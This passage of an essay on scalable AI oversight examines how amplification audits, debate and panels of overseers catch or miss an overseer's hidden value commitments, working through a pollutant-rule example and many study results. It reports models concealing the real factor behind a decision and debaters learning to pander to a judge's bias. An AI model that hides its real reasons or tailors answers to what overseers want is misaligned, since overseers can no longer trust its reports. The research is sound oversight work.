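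The most direct comparison is to swap the overseer. Hannah starts again from the root question, with the same sources and budget, and the auditor compares her answer with Hugh's. Unlike the other comparisons, this one doesn't require the auditor to guess where a commitment might be. It does require a second tree, a second competent overseer, and a repeat run by Hugh to show how much his answer varies between runs. The swap can't expose commitments that Hannah and Hugh share, such as their view of whose deaths count.

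If the answers differ, the auditor still has to find out why. The natural method, changing one leaf at a time, can miss the cause. Suppose Hugh uses 7% and also discards the study, which gives a benefit of $26 million. Changing only the rate to 3% raises the benefit to $82 million, and restoring only the study raises it to $53 million. The rule still fails in both cases, so the auditor might conclude that neither choice affects the verdict. But changing both gives $165 million, and the rule passes.

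Testing every combination would avoid this mistake, but ten disputed leaves with two options each produce 1,024 combinations. Testing them all is easy when the leaves are numbers in a formula, but it takes much more work when changing the answer at one leaf would change the overseer's later questions, because part of the tree then has to be rebuilt each time.

Varying the defaults is the comparison that takes the least work, and the auditor can often avoid listing values to try by calculating the break-even point. With 20 deaths and a rate of 3%, the rule passes if a prevented death is worth more than about $12.1 million. An official can judge that figure without trusting the auditor's idea of a plausible range. But this works only for numbers the auditor can see, so if the discount rate is inside borrowed software, someone has to inspect the software first.

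The auditor could also rewrite a subquestion neutrally, changing "Which studies are reliable enough to use?" to "How likely is each study to be right?" The copy at the root would then receive a probability it can use, and, as calculated earlier, even a fairly low probability can reverse Hugh's verdict. The auditor would need to rerun only that branch. Somebody other than Hugh should probably do the rewriting, since Leung and Urminsky found that prompting people to correct for their own narrow searches did little, while giving them broader results helped.

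Neutral wording may not be enough if the reader of the evidence already has a view. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave AI search agents questions about fictional worlds, sometimes with a wrong hypothesis from the user. The wrong hypothesis cut accuracy by 15 to 44 percentage points in six of the nine models analysed and had almost no effect on the other three. Two of the six, both versions of GPT-5.6, came across the opposing evidence far less often when given the hypothesis, so better queries might have helped them. Three others came across it about as often as they did without the hypothesis but still got more answers wrong. Accuracy was sometimes lower when instructions made agents open more of the opposing evidence.

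The last comparison adds a subquestion that the overseer left out. Hugh's tree counts only deaths, so the auditor might ask about illnesses that people survive. Hugh excluded other effects because none had a dependable dollar value, but the auditor doesn't need one. Hugh's benefit is about $18 million short of the cost, so the auditor only has to ask whether avoiding those illnesses is plausibly worth more than that today. The hard part is thinking of the question, which Ought's judges failed to do. An auditor who adds only benefits can also change the verdict as effectively as an overseer who discards studies, so supporters of each verdict should be able to propose additions.

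The table sets out which of the entry points from the worked example each kind of check would catch.

| Entry point | Step check | Comparison check | Main cost of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default numbers | Catches a rate outside the usual range | Vary the number or find the break-even point | Arithmetic, and access to any borrowed tool |
| Standard of evidence | Usually misses it, because strictness looks like quality control | Ask for a probability instead of a verdict | Rerunning one branch |
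| Definitions | Catches only those the checker finds odd | Rewrite the term | Rerunning every branch that uses it |
| Omitted effects | Misses them, because there is no step to check | Add a subquestion | Thinking of it, then building a new branch |
| Rule for combining answers | Catches bad arithmetic but not the choice of weights | Combine the same answers in another way | Arithmetic, if the tree recorded who gains and who loses |
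| Choice of subquestions at the root | Misses it | Swap the overseer | A whole new tree |

The last row is the most worrying, because Hannah would ask the same subquestions at the root as Hugh. Exposing the commitment takes an overseer who would have started with different subquestions, and an auditor has to know that such people exist before looking for one.

### Why the audit has to come before distillation

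Some comparison checks work on a finished model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looks for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. Its software makes two versions of an input that differ in one feature, and records whether the decision flips and whether the model cites that feature as a justification. These two checks closely resemble the first two tests for laundering, which are dependence and concealment.

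In one case, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It never mentioned religion. In the rejection, it described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and in the approval, it described the same ratio as outweighed by other strengths. Either explanation would look fine to someone checking each step. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved those from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12% of the cases where the sentence about religion changed the decision.

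An auditor could test a distilled model in a similar way by asking about the pollutant rule with several different discount rates, then seeing which answer matches the one the model gives when nobody specifies a rate. But the loan test works because religion is in the application, where the software can change it, and the question about the pollutant rule doesn't include the disputed study. The auditor would have to know the study exists in order to vary it, and after distillation there is no tree in which to find it. Detecting a small effect also takes thousands of similar cases, and a government may ask about this pollutant only once. To test a different overseer, the auditor would have to train a second model from the start.

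Auditing during training isn't simple either. Each transcript shows only one level of decomposition, so an auditor who wants to see the lowest-level subquestions has to ask the overseer to split questions that the model already answers with a single figure. The best time to audit is during the early rounds, when "What is the discount rate?" is still asked separately and its answer hasn't yet gone into the training data for harder questions.

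Having a second overseer answer every subquestion would double the number of overseer calls, which are already the most resource-intensive part of the process. Even the toy problems in the original amplification experiments took thousands of calls. Developers would more likely audit a sample. Only a few leaf questions decide any verdict, and a random sample would miss most of them, so it would make more sense to start with the questions whose answers many others rely on.

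Whatever the auditor finds has to go into the final answer, because distillation discards everything else. If the auditor only files a report, the model still learns to give $82 million as the value of the benefits. The overseer would have to train the model on an answer such as "At a 3% discount rate, the rule fails if you reject the disputed study, but passes if you give it more than about a one-in-five chance of being right."

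## Whether debate corrects judges who already hold a view

An auditor can miss a commitment by failing to think of the question that would expose it. Debate, another scalable oversight method, gives that search to an AI system that can win by finding the question. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case.

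Suppose two agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge hadn't thought about passports but can easily weigh the point once an agent raises it. Debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

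Amplification answers every subquestion in a tree, whereas a debate follows a single branch that the debaters choose. If a strong opponent can't find a branch that refutes an answer, that is evidence the whole tree supports it.

### An opponent with a reason to look

When Hugh asks a copy of himself for the critic's case, the copy has the same blind spots, which a debater may not share. Suppose one agent says the pollutant rule fails because its benefits are worth only $82 million. The other can try to win by pointing out that this figure leaves out a study that would double the benefits, or that nobody counted the illnesses people survive. Unlike the critics in Ought's film-review experiment, a debater can say that something is missing.

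However, debaters learn what persuades the judge they have. If Hugh always dismisses the disputed study, an agent that raises it will keep losing, and training will teach it to stop. For this reason, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier of the judge. Debate may make a biased judge less biased if the judge is willing to adjust, because the debaters can point out the bias, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed may get debates even more slanted than before. This is an intuition about how judges behave, and experiments with people who hold strong views can test it.

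### Pandemic claims and opposing beliefs

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States about where COVID-19 came from and whether vaccines and masks work. They chose 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and the vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Each judge first answered true or false and gave a confidence rating. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds and took questions from the judge, who then judged the claim again. For comparison, the judges also heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

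| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues describe the benefit as largest for mainstream judges, but this is true only when debate is compared with the single adviser, because the adviser made mainstream judges less accurate. When the adviser argued against a correct first answer, mainstream judges gave it up in about 60% of sessions and sceptics in 39%. Among sceptics, debate's lead over the adviser could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

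The comparison wasn't randomised either. All 68 judges worked with the single adviser first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Both the practice and the selection could have favoured debate. The 7-point gains don't depend on the adviser sessions, but they come from judges chosen partly for how well they reason.

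A bigger problem for anyone interested in ideology is that the judges' opposing beliefs about the pandemic had little effect on their overall accuracy before the debates. Sceptics were right 62% of the time and mainstream judges 64%, as the first column of the table shows. This makes sense for many of the claims, since a person's opinion of vaccines doesn't help them judge how long droplets from talking hang in the air. If a judge's error didn't come from their worldview, correcting it doesn't show that debate can overcome a worldview.

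Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the judge. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as the human judges. With personas copied from the participants' backgrounds and pandemic beliefs, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and could tailor their arguments. Rahman and colleagues see this as promising for automated oversight. But the model's verdicts on debates matched those of the participants no more often with a persona (66% of the time) than without one (68%). Its higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how a human sceptic would respond.

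### A harder test of false beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tied the judges' beliefs to their mistakes much more closely. The researchers wrote a true and a false general belief about each of ten scientific and technical topics, then wrote pairs of specific claims that fit one belief or the other. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and will find it easier to believe that the government paid for research and gave up. About half the judges started with the false general belief. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

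Among the 92 judges who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one. A separate group of 80 judges heard a single adviser. Their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The results are less encouraging when split by belief. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with the true general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the false one. The second gain is larger, but it wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.163), and more than half of the judges with the false belief still chose the wrong answer after an AI system had defended the right one. A developer who trained a model on these judges' verdicts would reward the false claim more often than the true one.

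Some of that gain might also come from judges guessing again. Most of the false-belief group began with the wrong answer, so even random switching would have produced more corrections than mistakes, and it is fairer to compare switching rates. Of the 36 who began wrong, 13 switched, and of the 9 who began right, 2 did. Those numbers are too small to show that judges were more likely to switch to the right answer than away from it. Across all 92 judges, the rates were 35% and 11%, which is much better evidence that they were.

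Debate also does not stop judges from responding to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetoric designed to exploit common biases moved human verdicts 8.6 points towards the side using it, whether that side was right or wrong.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. They had 89 other judges read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about a different claim on the same topic. These judges were right 58.4% of the time. The paper's abstract reports that the benefit transfers, but the data don't establish this. The test against chance gave p = 1.0 after correction, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Carro and colleagues point out that the figure is almost the same as the 57.6% in the main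 experiment, but the true accuracy could be anywhere from 13 points lower to 15 points higher than in that experiment. The rise from the judges' 50.6% accuracy on the earlier question doesn't measure learning either, because the two questions were different.

Transfer would matter a great deal in a tree, because if a debate persuades Hugh to give one disputed study some weight but he still applies his old standard to the next study, somebody has to hold a separate debate at every leaf where the standard comes up.

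### AI judges

Developers can't pay people to judge every debate, so they would probably use AI judges for most of them. Carro and colleagues tested several AI judges, both without an assigned belief and with an instruction to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after a debate, and an asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief (half true, half false) |
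|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90%* | 52% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60%* |

The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, because some of the AI judges did improve. Others got worse, including Gemma-3-4B, a small open model whose accuracy fell from 72% to 48%. Results also varied among judges assigned a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. These judges had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons, so a judge that kept its view may only have been following the first part. All of these models are well behind the current ones.

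The debaters in that study hadn't been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the debaters had been, and letting the first one reply to its opponent's criticism helped a weakened AI judge more than a standard one. With that reply, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy under the standard judge without it. AI judges can gain from debate in some settings, but a given model may not.

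### Judges who know what the AI thinks

A judge with no opinion on the subject may still lean towards an answer because an AI system gave it, as an official might when Hugh's figures come from a model that is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, beginning with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. People who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, which suggested that ordinary people could oversee a model by cross-examining it.

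Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6). Accuracy was highest when they sent none. This suggests that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but it provides no oversight once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The evidence is indirect, since people presumably also talk for longer about harder questions. The pattern didn't appear in a reading task, where participants had no relevant knowledge of their own.

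The researchers then ran two experiments with questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. In the first, 192 people could talk to an AI model, and half of them also saw AI-written arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it without seeing the arguments were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answers. Those who saw both arguments reached 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone. In the extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that seeing both arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones where oversight matters.

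In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received AI-written research questions to help them check the answer. Those with the research questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, whereas accepting every answer would have scored 75%. After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Some wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support. The research questions weren't much help, because when GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

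None of this counts against debate with several turns, which Recchia and colleagues say they didn't test. If anything, it shows why an opponent might help, since participants failed to find the contrary evidence and an opponent's job is to produce it. But it does raise the standard debate has to meet. The single advisers in the experiments by Rahman and Carro argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted them would be wrong half the time. A real adviser chooses its own answer and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method helped human judges do better than they did with advice from a frontier model that chose its own answer.

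### Questions without an answer key

All these experiments score judges against a known answer. Carro and colleagues explain in an appendix that people hold their strongest views on politically divisive subjects, but those subjects often have no agreed right answer, so researchers can't measure accuracy. Rahman and colleagues likewise kept only claims they could verify with reliable sources. On a question with no agreed answer, a debate might change a judge's mind without improving the judgement.

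The experiments therefore test whether debate corrects false beliefs. Hugh's 7% discount rate may not be a false belief. If a debate moved him to 3%, Hannah would call it a correction, but someone who agreed with his original rate would call it manipulation. An experiment on value questions would need another measure of success, such as whether Hugh and Hannah could agree, after the same debate, on which premise they dispute.

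*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* is the closest existing test. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, with a small Claude model as judge. The judge tended to pick the same side of a question when the debate was repeated with different debaters. Agreement was about 85%, compared with 78% when it heard a single adviser. The researchers infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. That may be right, but they measured only the debaters' beliefs. Some dilemmas also have a side that is easier to defend, which would make the verdicts consistent even with an open-minded judge.

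The debaters' behaviour is more worrying. Before each debate, one debater could choose which side to defend. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with its own earlier answer, it often switched to the side that would suit the judge. Without the description, it rarely switched. In the original proposal, both agents choose their answers and may choose the same one. If both expect Hugh to reject the disputed study, both may leave it out, and the debate will be about something else.

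### What a debater could still do for Hugh

A debate can be useful even if Hugh doesn't change his mind. Whether the verdict depends on the disputed study has a right answer once the other figures are fixed. At a 3% discount rate, the rule passes with the study and fails without it. A debater can show this with arithmetic, and Hugh can accept it while still distrusting the study. The evidence from questions with known answers should apply better to debates about what a conclusion depends on than to debates about the conclusion itself.

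An opponent could also find out how much of a commitment is about values. Debate might correct Hugh's 7% if it rests on a factual mistake. Otherwise, the opponent can identify the premise behind it but can't refute that premise.

The best answer for an agent to defend would then be a conditional one that states how likely the disputed study must be to be right for the rule to pass. The answer itself has to include this condition, because Irving and colleagues expect a trained agent to answer without holding a debate, and users would never see a premise that came up only in the argument. Irving's later rule, which lets one debater overturn a small share of the judge's answers, also encourages debaters to give conditional answers.

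Judges would have to reward such answers. Their instructions are in ordinary language, so developers could tell them to prefer an answer that states any premise on which competent people disagree. Hugh might follow this instruction for the discount rate, which he knows is controversial, but if he considers a study worthless, he might still see a condition about it as clutter. The format also gives an agent that can win by raising the study no reason to raise the discount rate as well, so the judge may learn about one disputed premise and assume it is the only one.

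The agents must also identify when a premise is in dispute. Rahman and colleagues used two copies of GPT-4o as debaters, and the October 2026 study used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. If the model and the judge share an assumption about whose deaths count, two copies of the model can argue opposite sides without either one disputing it.

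## Whether a panel of differing overseers removes the bias

An assumption that Hugh shares with his auditor and both debaters can survive auditing and debate. The obvious remedy is a panel that includes Hannah and other overseers who disagree with him.

A panel could reduce bias by pooling its members' judgements, so that opposite leans cancel out. It could also show readers where its members disagree, and therefore which commitments the answer depends on. These aims conflict to some extent, because pooling replaces a disagreement with a single answer.

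### What pooling can cancel

Suppose n overseers estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is 1/n² times the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, which simplifies to:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For ten overseers correlated at 0.5, this is 0.55σ². About 1.8 independent overseers (1/0.55) would do as well. Recruiting more people doesn't help much, because the ρ term stays the same however large n gets. A panel correlated at 0.5 can never do better than two independent overseers, and adding members, like adding copies of Hugh, doesn't remove a lean they all share.

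Equal and opposite leans cancel when averaged. If Hugh leans by 0.2 in log-odds against the pollutant rule and Hannah by 0.2 in favour, their average is zero. But if a second person with Hugh's views joins, the average leans about 0.07 against the rule. Pooling moves the answer to the centre of the panel, so its neutrality depends on how the members are chosen.

Much of the evidence on politically mixed panels comes from the US federal appeals courts, where three judges hear most cases. In *Judges Judging Judges*, Cohen and Dehejia (2025) studied more than 400,000 cases from 1985 to 2020, treating the assignment of cases to panels as random. In published decisions after 2000, panels with one Democratic nominee reversed trial judges nominated by Republican presidents 2.4 percentage points more often than all-Republican panels did. The difference was 6.5 points for panels with two Democratic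 nominees and about 13 points for panels with three.

A lone Republican nominee on a mostly Democratic panel therefore lowered the reversal rate by about 7 points. Colleagues may persuade one another, or replacing one judge may sometimes change the majority simply because judges from both parties vote both ways. Either way, mixed panels gave intermediate results that still depended on who was sitting. Cohen (2025), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, finds this dependence in types of case that make up about 90% of the courts' work. Nobody has an answer key for these cases either, so the intermediate results may be no more correct than the others.

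### Using different models as different overseers

Developers might try to assemble a varied panel cheaply by using models from several companies. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models were equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, though the formula above gives 1.2. According to earlier research that Spiro cites, the typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

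The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share a bias. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcome. Two people who give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors and no bias. But all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove that bias.

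Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoids the coin-toss problem by having models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli scored nine models from seven families against the majority view of 100 people. The models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. The panel was right 72% of the time, no better than its best member, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps.

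Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they more often make the same ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better.

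Like the Fermi problems, these tasks measure shared mistakes rather than shared values. *PoliticsBench* (2026) comes closer to politics. To score the political lean of other models' answers, its researchers chose three judges that seemed to span the available range, with Grok 4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1 mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the centre. The three agreed closely. All three gave nearly the same moderately left score to a response that the researchers had written to be balanced. The response may have leaned left, but if it didn't, the judges shared a lean that their political range didn't cancel.

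A panel like this could make laundering worse. Readers who hear that models from three rival companies agree will probably trust the answer more than the agreement justifies. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

### When overseers see one another's answers

Panel members could also confer. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, tested what happens when judgements pass between people with the same bias. They briefly showed participants 100 blue and green dots and paid them for correctly identifying the more common colour. Some participants also earned a bonus for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. The bonus gave these participants a reason to hope for that colour but no reason to report it.

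In the first experiment, participants with the bonus who worked alone chose their paid colour 56.2% of the time. Others, who saw how eight earlier participants with the same incentive had judged the same dots, chose it 61.8% of the time, but they were also more accurate (64.6% against 60.8%). Hardy and colleagues explain this by assuming that people take others' judgements at face value. Those judgements contain information about the dots, but also a bias that the next group adds to its own.

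Their remedy is to resample the judgements before passing them on. The software estimates each participant's bias, then weights each judgement by p/q, where p is the chance that someone in the wider population would make it and q is the chance that this participant would. A judgement that goes against a participant's bias gets more weight. The next group might then see that six out of eight people chose green, instead of seven.

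In a second experiment, with 2,464 people, participants in half the networks were paid to see blue and those in the other half to see green. They chose the colour they were paid to see 54.0% of the time when working alone, 56.7% in an ordinary network and 54.5% in a network with resampling. Resampling kept nearly all the accuracy gained from being in a network. It also worked in a third experiment, in which the most biased people were the most likely to have their judgements passed on.

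Resampling therefore removed most of the bias that the network added, but left people about as biased as they were alone. It also depends on variation within the network. If every copy of Hugh says 7%, there is no other answer to give more weight to. Somebody also has to choose the wider population, which was balanced here because the experimenters recruited equal numbers for each colour. Hardy and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on subjects that matter to people's identities, and the dots used in this experiment presumably did not.

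Conferring can also reduce bias. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2023) describes a 2019 experiment in which Republicans and Democrats estimated the answers to politically loaded factual questions. After people exchanged estimates within their own party, both parties' estimates were more accurate and closer together. The results may differ from those of the dots experiments because these participants saw an average of numerical estimates, while participants in the dots experiments saw a count of votes, which can make a slight lean look like a strong one.

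A panel of AI agents may lose its variety of views when its members confer. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), models with left-wing and right-wing personas disagreed about what counted as hate speech. But *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) cites research in which agents with different personas became more alike as they debated, and warns that their eventual consensus may have "aligned positions that were never meaningfully apart". *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reduced bias by mixing agents with different temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. However, agents that differ only in randomness still have the same values.

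### A panel at every node or a tree for each overseer

Suppose the panel consists of Hannah, Hugh and a third overseer, Omar. They could vote on each subquestion and pass the majority's answer up the tree, or each could run a separate tree and vote only on the final answers. The two methods can produce opposite verdicts.

In the pollutant example, the rule passes only if the panel uses the disputed study (p) and discounts at 3% instead of 7% (q). Hannah accepts both. Hugh, as in his second tree, accepts 3% but rejects the study. Omar accepts the study but insists on 7%.

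| | p: the study is reliable enough | q: the rate should be 3% | p and q: the rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugh | No | Yes | No |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A panel that votes at every node accepts the study and the 3% figure, each by two votes to one, and concludes that the rule passes. If each member works through a separate tree instead, the rule fails by two votes to one, even though nobody has changed their mind or made a mistake.

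The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager identified this problem in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant breached it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general version the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three employees vote on giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works, and that the loss is bearable, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice because each rejects one premise. If a panel votes at every node, the final answer could likewise be one that every overseer on the panel thinks is wrong.

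List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can always produce consistent collective views if it must work for any combination of consistent individual views, give every person equal weight and treat every proposition in the same way. In the table's three-person example, the claims p, q and "not both p and q" each have exactly two supporters, so such a rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them all, because that means accepting "not p", "not q" and "both p and q".

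Passing numbers up the tree instead of votes doesn't solve the problem either. In the original trees, Hannah and Hugh both expect 40 deaths but use discount rates of 3% and 7%. If they average their rates at the node, they get 5%, which gives a benefit of $93 million, and the rule fails. If they instead average their final answers of $165 million and $53 million, they get $109 million and the rule passes. Combining their views at the node favoured the rule in the vote but counts against it here, so neither design is reliably more cautious.

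A panel at every node gives a verdict that follows from the reasons the majority accepted, and its members can correct one another's factual mistakes before they spread. Separate trees, however, never return a verdict that most of the overseers reject. List and Pettit point out that voting on premises requires agreement about which claims are the premises, and that there is "no independent mark of priority" to settle this. For example, someone who is sure that the pollutant rule is wasteful could reasonably take that as a reason to doubt the study. An organiser who can guess how the overseers will vote can pick the design that gives the result they want.

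Another advantage of separate trees is that each overseer writes their own subquestions. With a panel at every node, all the members answer a question in one person's wording. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that mixing model families didn't make errors independent when all the judges had the same prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (2026), groups of different models were less biased when other settings also varied than when only the model did.

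### Reporting where the trees part

The dilemma arises because the panel has to return one verdict. List and Pettit consider a rule under which the group endorses only what everyone accepts. They think it would leave most groups unable to act, which is a serious objection for a court. But an amplified model that advises a government doesn't have to make the decision, and Hannah, Hugh and Omar agree on a good deal. They all accept the cost, the arithmetic and the conditions under which the rule passes. Their separate trees could therefore produce a joint answer:

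> The tighter limit would cost $100 million. With the disputed study and a 3% discount rate, its benefits are worth $165 million, so it passes. Without the study they are worth $82 million, and at a 7% rate $53 million, so it fails in either case.

All three overseers could endorse this answer. An official who reads it learns about both the study and the discount rate, and doesn't need to know how the overseers would have voted. Distillation could also preserve the disagreement, as it could any caveat in the final answer.

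It is easy to find where the trees differ here because all three overseers asked the same subquestions. Suppose a fourth overseer thinks, as Congress did in the Clean Air Act, that the government should ask what level of the pollutant endangers health. That overseer's tree would have no discount rate to compare with those in the other trees. The joint answer would then have to include the overseers' disagreement about what the question is, which is harder to summarise but probably more useful to know about.

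A panel's joint answer can't reveal assumptions that all its members share, such as a view about whose deaths count, and neither can swapping one overseer for another. The choice of panel members therefore matters a great deal.

### Who picks the panel

Whoever chooses the panel has much of the power that a single overseer would have had. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues compared panels drawn from four families of AI models. Changing the mix from equal representation of the families changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

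The usual answer is to balance the panel between left and right, which also has a mathematical attraction. List and Pettit describe a case in which an odd number of members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. Majority votes are then consistent, so the discursive dilemma can't occur. But the votes also match the middle member's views on every question, so whoever picks the panel is in effect picking that member.

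Real disagreements may not fit on a single axis. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, publishes a note under a post only if raters who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. It works out who disagrees with whom by using past ratings to place every rater on one axis. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found at least two axes. One separated left from right, and they interpret the other, which was largely independent of politics, as trust in institutions.

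The missing axis seems to matter. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that were neutral on the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. Even so, Hugh and Hannah's disagreement about the study might have nothing to do with how they vote, so a panel balanced between left and right could consist entirely of people who trust official health studies, or entirely of people who don't.

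Random selection would take the choice of panel members away from the organiser, and citizens' assemblies often use a version of it. *The Deliberative Deficit* notes that this isn't an option for AI models because there is no population of them to sample from. Random selection would also produce a panel with few specialists. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Americans across the political spectrum thought expert juries more legitimate than lay ones for moderating online content, though the difference was smaller among Republicans. Respondents thought lay juries more legitimate when they were larger, better qualified or able to discuss the case.

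Reporting where the overseers' decomposition trees diverge makes the choice of panel matter less, though it doesn't remove the problem. If a second person with Hugh's views joins, a majority vote or an average may change, but the conditions in the joint answer stay the same. An overseer with a new objection adds a condition. Leaving out how many overseers supported each verdict also makes sense, because readers would treat the count as evidence when it mostly reflects who was invited onto the panel.

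### False balance on settled facts

Adding a wider range of views can make the answer worse. Suppose good evidence shows that the pollutant damages lungs, and Hannah puts the probability at 99%. If the organiser adds somebody who puts it at 1%, their average is 50%, which is a much worse answer than Hannah's. Separate trees would avoid the averaging, but they might still list the harm as a point of disagreement, which could lead an official to think the question is open.

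A panel needs to represent different views only on contested commitments, not on settled facts. Testing overseers on questions with known answers would exclude some people who get settled facts wrong, such as facts about lungs. A politically balanced group can also judge facts well. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which a small, balanced crowd matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news.

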